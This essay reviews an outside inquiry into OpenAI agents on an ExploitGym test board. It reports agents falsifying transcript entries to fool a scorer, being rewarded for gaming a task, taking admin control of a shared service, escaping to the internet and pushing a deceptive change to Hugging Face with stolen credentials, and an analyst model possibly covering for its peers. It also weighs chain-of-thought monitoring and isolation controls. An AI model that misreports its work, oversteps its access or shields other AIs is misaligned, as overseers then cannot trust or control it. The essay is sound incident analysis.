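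The order of events favours the outside investigators' account of the motive over OpenAI's, which is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little reason to steal flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent much of their effort trying to fool such a scorer, but OpenAI was not running one, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

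A written solution could still have helped an agent make its answer look legitimate, so the two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis. An experiment would be better evidence than the written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Investigators could add an accurate description of the scorer to an agent's context just before the agent joined the attack, resample from there, and count how many new runs still joined.

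### Missing evidence

The investigators could not have run that experiment on the main model. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This may have been a sensible safety measure. OpenAI says it moved the weights to restricted storage, so they still exist, and the company could allow a supervised test later.

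The transcripts also had gaps. The test machines sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its most recent activity from the record. The investigators estimate that they lost 3–4% of the agents' activity on the board this way. In one transcript, an agent noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early, including one for an agent that posted a message two hours after its transcript stopped. Altogether, the data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

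The copy of the message board may be imperfect, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrative control of the system that ran the service. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service and an earlier message board disappeared. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so some of the earlier board's messages may survive.

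### Can both statements about tampering be true?

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the command or result shown did not match what had happened. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators found no sign that any agent had changed an earlier entry after the system recorded it.

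OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two statements are compatible if OpenAI means that nobody altered a log after the event, in which case the logs preserved false information unchanged. They are also compatible if the graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents could not influence, or if OpenAI was describing attempts during training and not these 96 transcripts.

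If OpenAI means that its logs accurately record what the agents did, the statement is hard to accept. The investigators had what they believed were the real transcripts, and they thought a scorer that checked the agents' methods would probably have used the same transcripts. Neither report settles the question, but OpenAI could do so by comparing each falsified entry in the 96 runs with what its graders and monitors received.

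### A participant as the analyst

The three investigators could not read all the evidence in six days. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 100 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

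Some of the Sol agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, Sol often sided with the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

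Sol could also have misled the investigators deliberately. Other copies of it had cooperated in activity they recognised as out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made Sol more likely to protect them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have spotted any.

This affects some findings much more than others. A person can check a text search by repeating it, or an estimated time by comparing it with an exact one. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much more vulnerable to error, because it depends on Sol having reported every case it saw. An early search for deception had missed the falsified entries. The investigators could have reduced the risk by giving a sample of the work to another company's model, or by planting known examples of deception to see how many Sol caught. But they could not have covered this much material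 without AI, and any inquiry of this size will face the same problem.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. It also found that training had rewarded related behaviour. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal.

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence | Type |
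|---|---|---|
| Very hard tasks led agents to the board | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these | Correlation |
| Longer runs made misconduct more likely | Agents with more reasoning effort used the board more often | Correlation, possibly experiment |
| Training rewarded agents for going out of bounds | Individual training runs in which an agent broke the limits and received a reward | Records |
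| This made the behaviour more common | Probing of infrastructure rose over part of one training run | Correlation |
| Production settings reduce the behaviour | It fell more than a hundredfold in a later test | Experiment |

The first correlation is very strong. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total, and each was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. But an agent with an impossible task keeps running after one with an easy task has finished, so it has more time to find the board. OpenAI's figures do not separate the effect of failing from the effect of running longer. OpenAI could separate them by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks, stopping all of them after the same amount of work, and comparing how many in each group had started looking for a way around the rules.

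The figures on reasoning effort may be closer to experimental results, because OpenAI chose how much effort to allow. If that choice didn't depend on the task, the extra effort probably caused some of the extra participation.

The training records show that the model was rewarded for misconduct. In one run, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such rewards could plausibly have caused the later behaviour, and the rise in probing is consistent with that explanation. However, the model was also becoming more capable during the same training run, which could have led to more probing even without the rewards. OpenAI would have to train one version with those rewards and one without to find out how much they contributed.

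#### The hundredfold fall

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Of OpenAI's causal claims, only this one clearly rests on an experiment. If the drop is real and applies to the incident, the absence of those instructions and software was a major contributing factor.

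OpenAI gives too little detail to judge the improvement it reports. It calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. If 20% of runs misbehaved under the original settings, showing a rate below 0.2% would take about 1,500 runs without a failure. OpenAI credits the improvement to the ChatGPT software in one part of its report and to the Codex software in another. The test also changed the instructions and the software together, so either could be responsible. It is unclear whether the tested agents could find a board with hundreds of other agents already on it, which was an important part of the real situation.

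OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about cheating and hacking. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its search for this kind of behaviour, so the system's success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

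### The corrective plan

In early July, before the attack, heavy activity by agents brought down the shared service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the weakness they had found and limited what agents could request. Three early attempts to reach the outside internet through the new version failed, but less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent succeeded by exploiting a different weakness.

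Under OpenAI's new plan, high-risk tests must run in isolated virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls and no direct or indirect access to the internet. OpenAI is extending the monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also adding training against misconduct and thresholds for intervening when misconduct appears during training. Finally, it is setting rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run.

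The isolation measures are probably the strongest part of OpenAI's response, because they can work even if OpenAI is wrong about why the agents misbehaved. The new training depends much more on that explanation being right. The response rules address a known lapse on 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it did not need to stop. Staff called out to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has set no target for how rarely its models should misbehave in this way, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the training has worked.

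### How independent was the inquiry?

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Jackson and Ford also criticise the size of the team, the late arrival of the fuller data and the use of Sol. The agreed dates left out the start of the agents' unauthorised communication in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Some of the agents on 19 July ran on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra.

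OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. Air accident investigators, by contrast, do not depend on airlines to invite them back. Some basic facts are still private. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents.

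Even so, the inquiry provided information that OpenAI's report alone would not have. It gave a different account of the agents' motive and revealed the falsified entries. The investigators also measured how incomplete their first transcripts were, and OpenAI responded by supplying about four times as many. They published their methods and error rates, so readers can see which conclusions are weak. This is a good result for an inquiry with no legal powers, but it depended on OpenAI's continued cooperation.

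A second case could show whether other companies will accept similar scrutiny. In September 2026 METR announced an inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's agents, but it appears not to have published any findings by early December. Its two autumn publications on Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's own report. METR's evaluators saw much more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.
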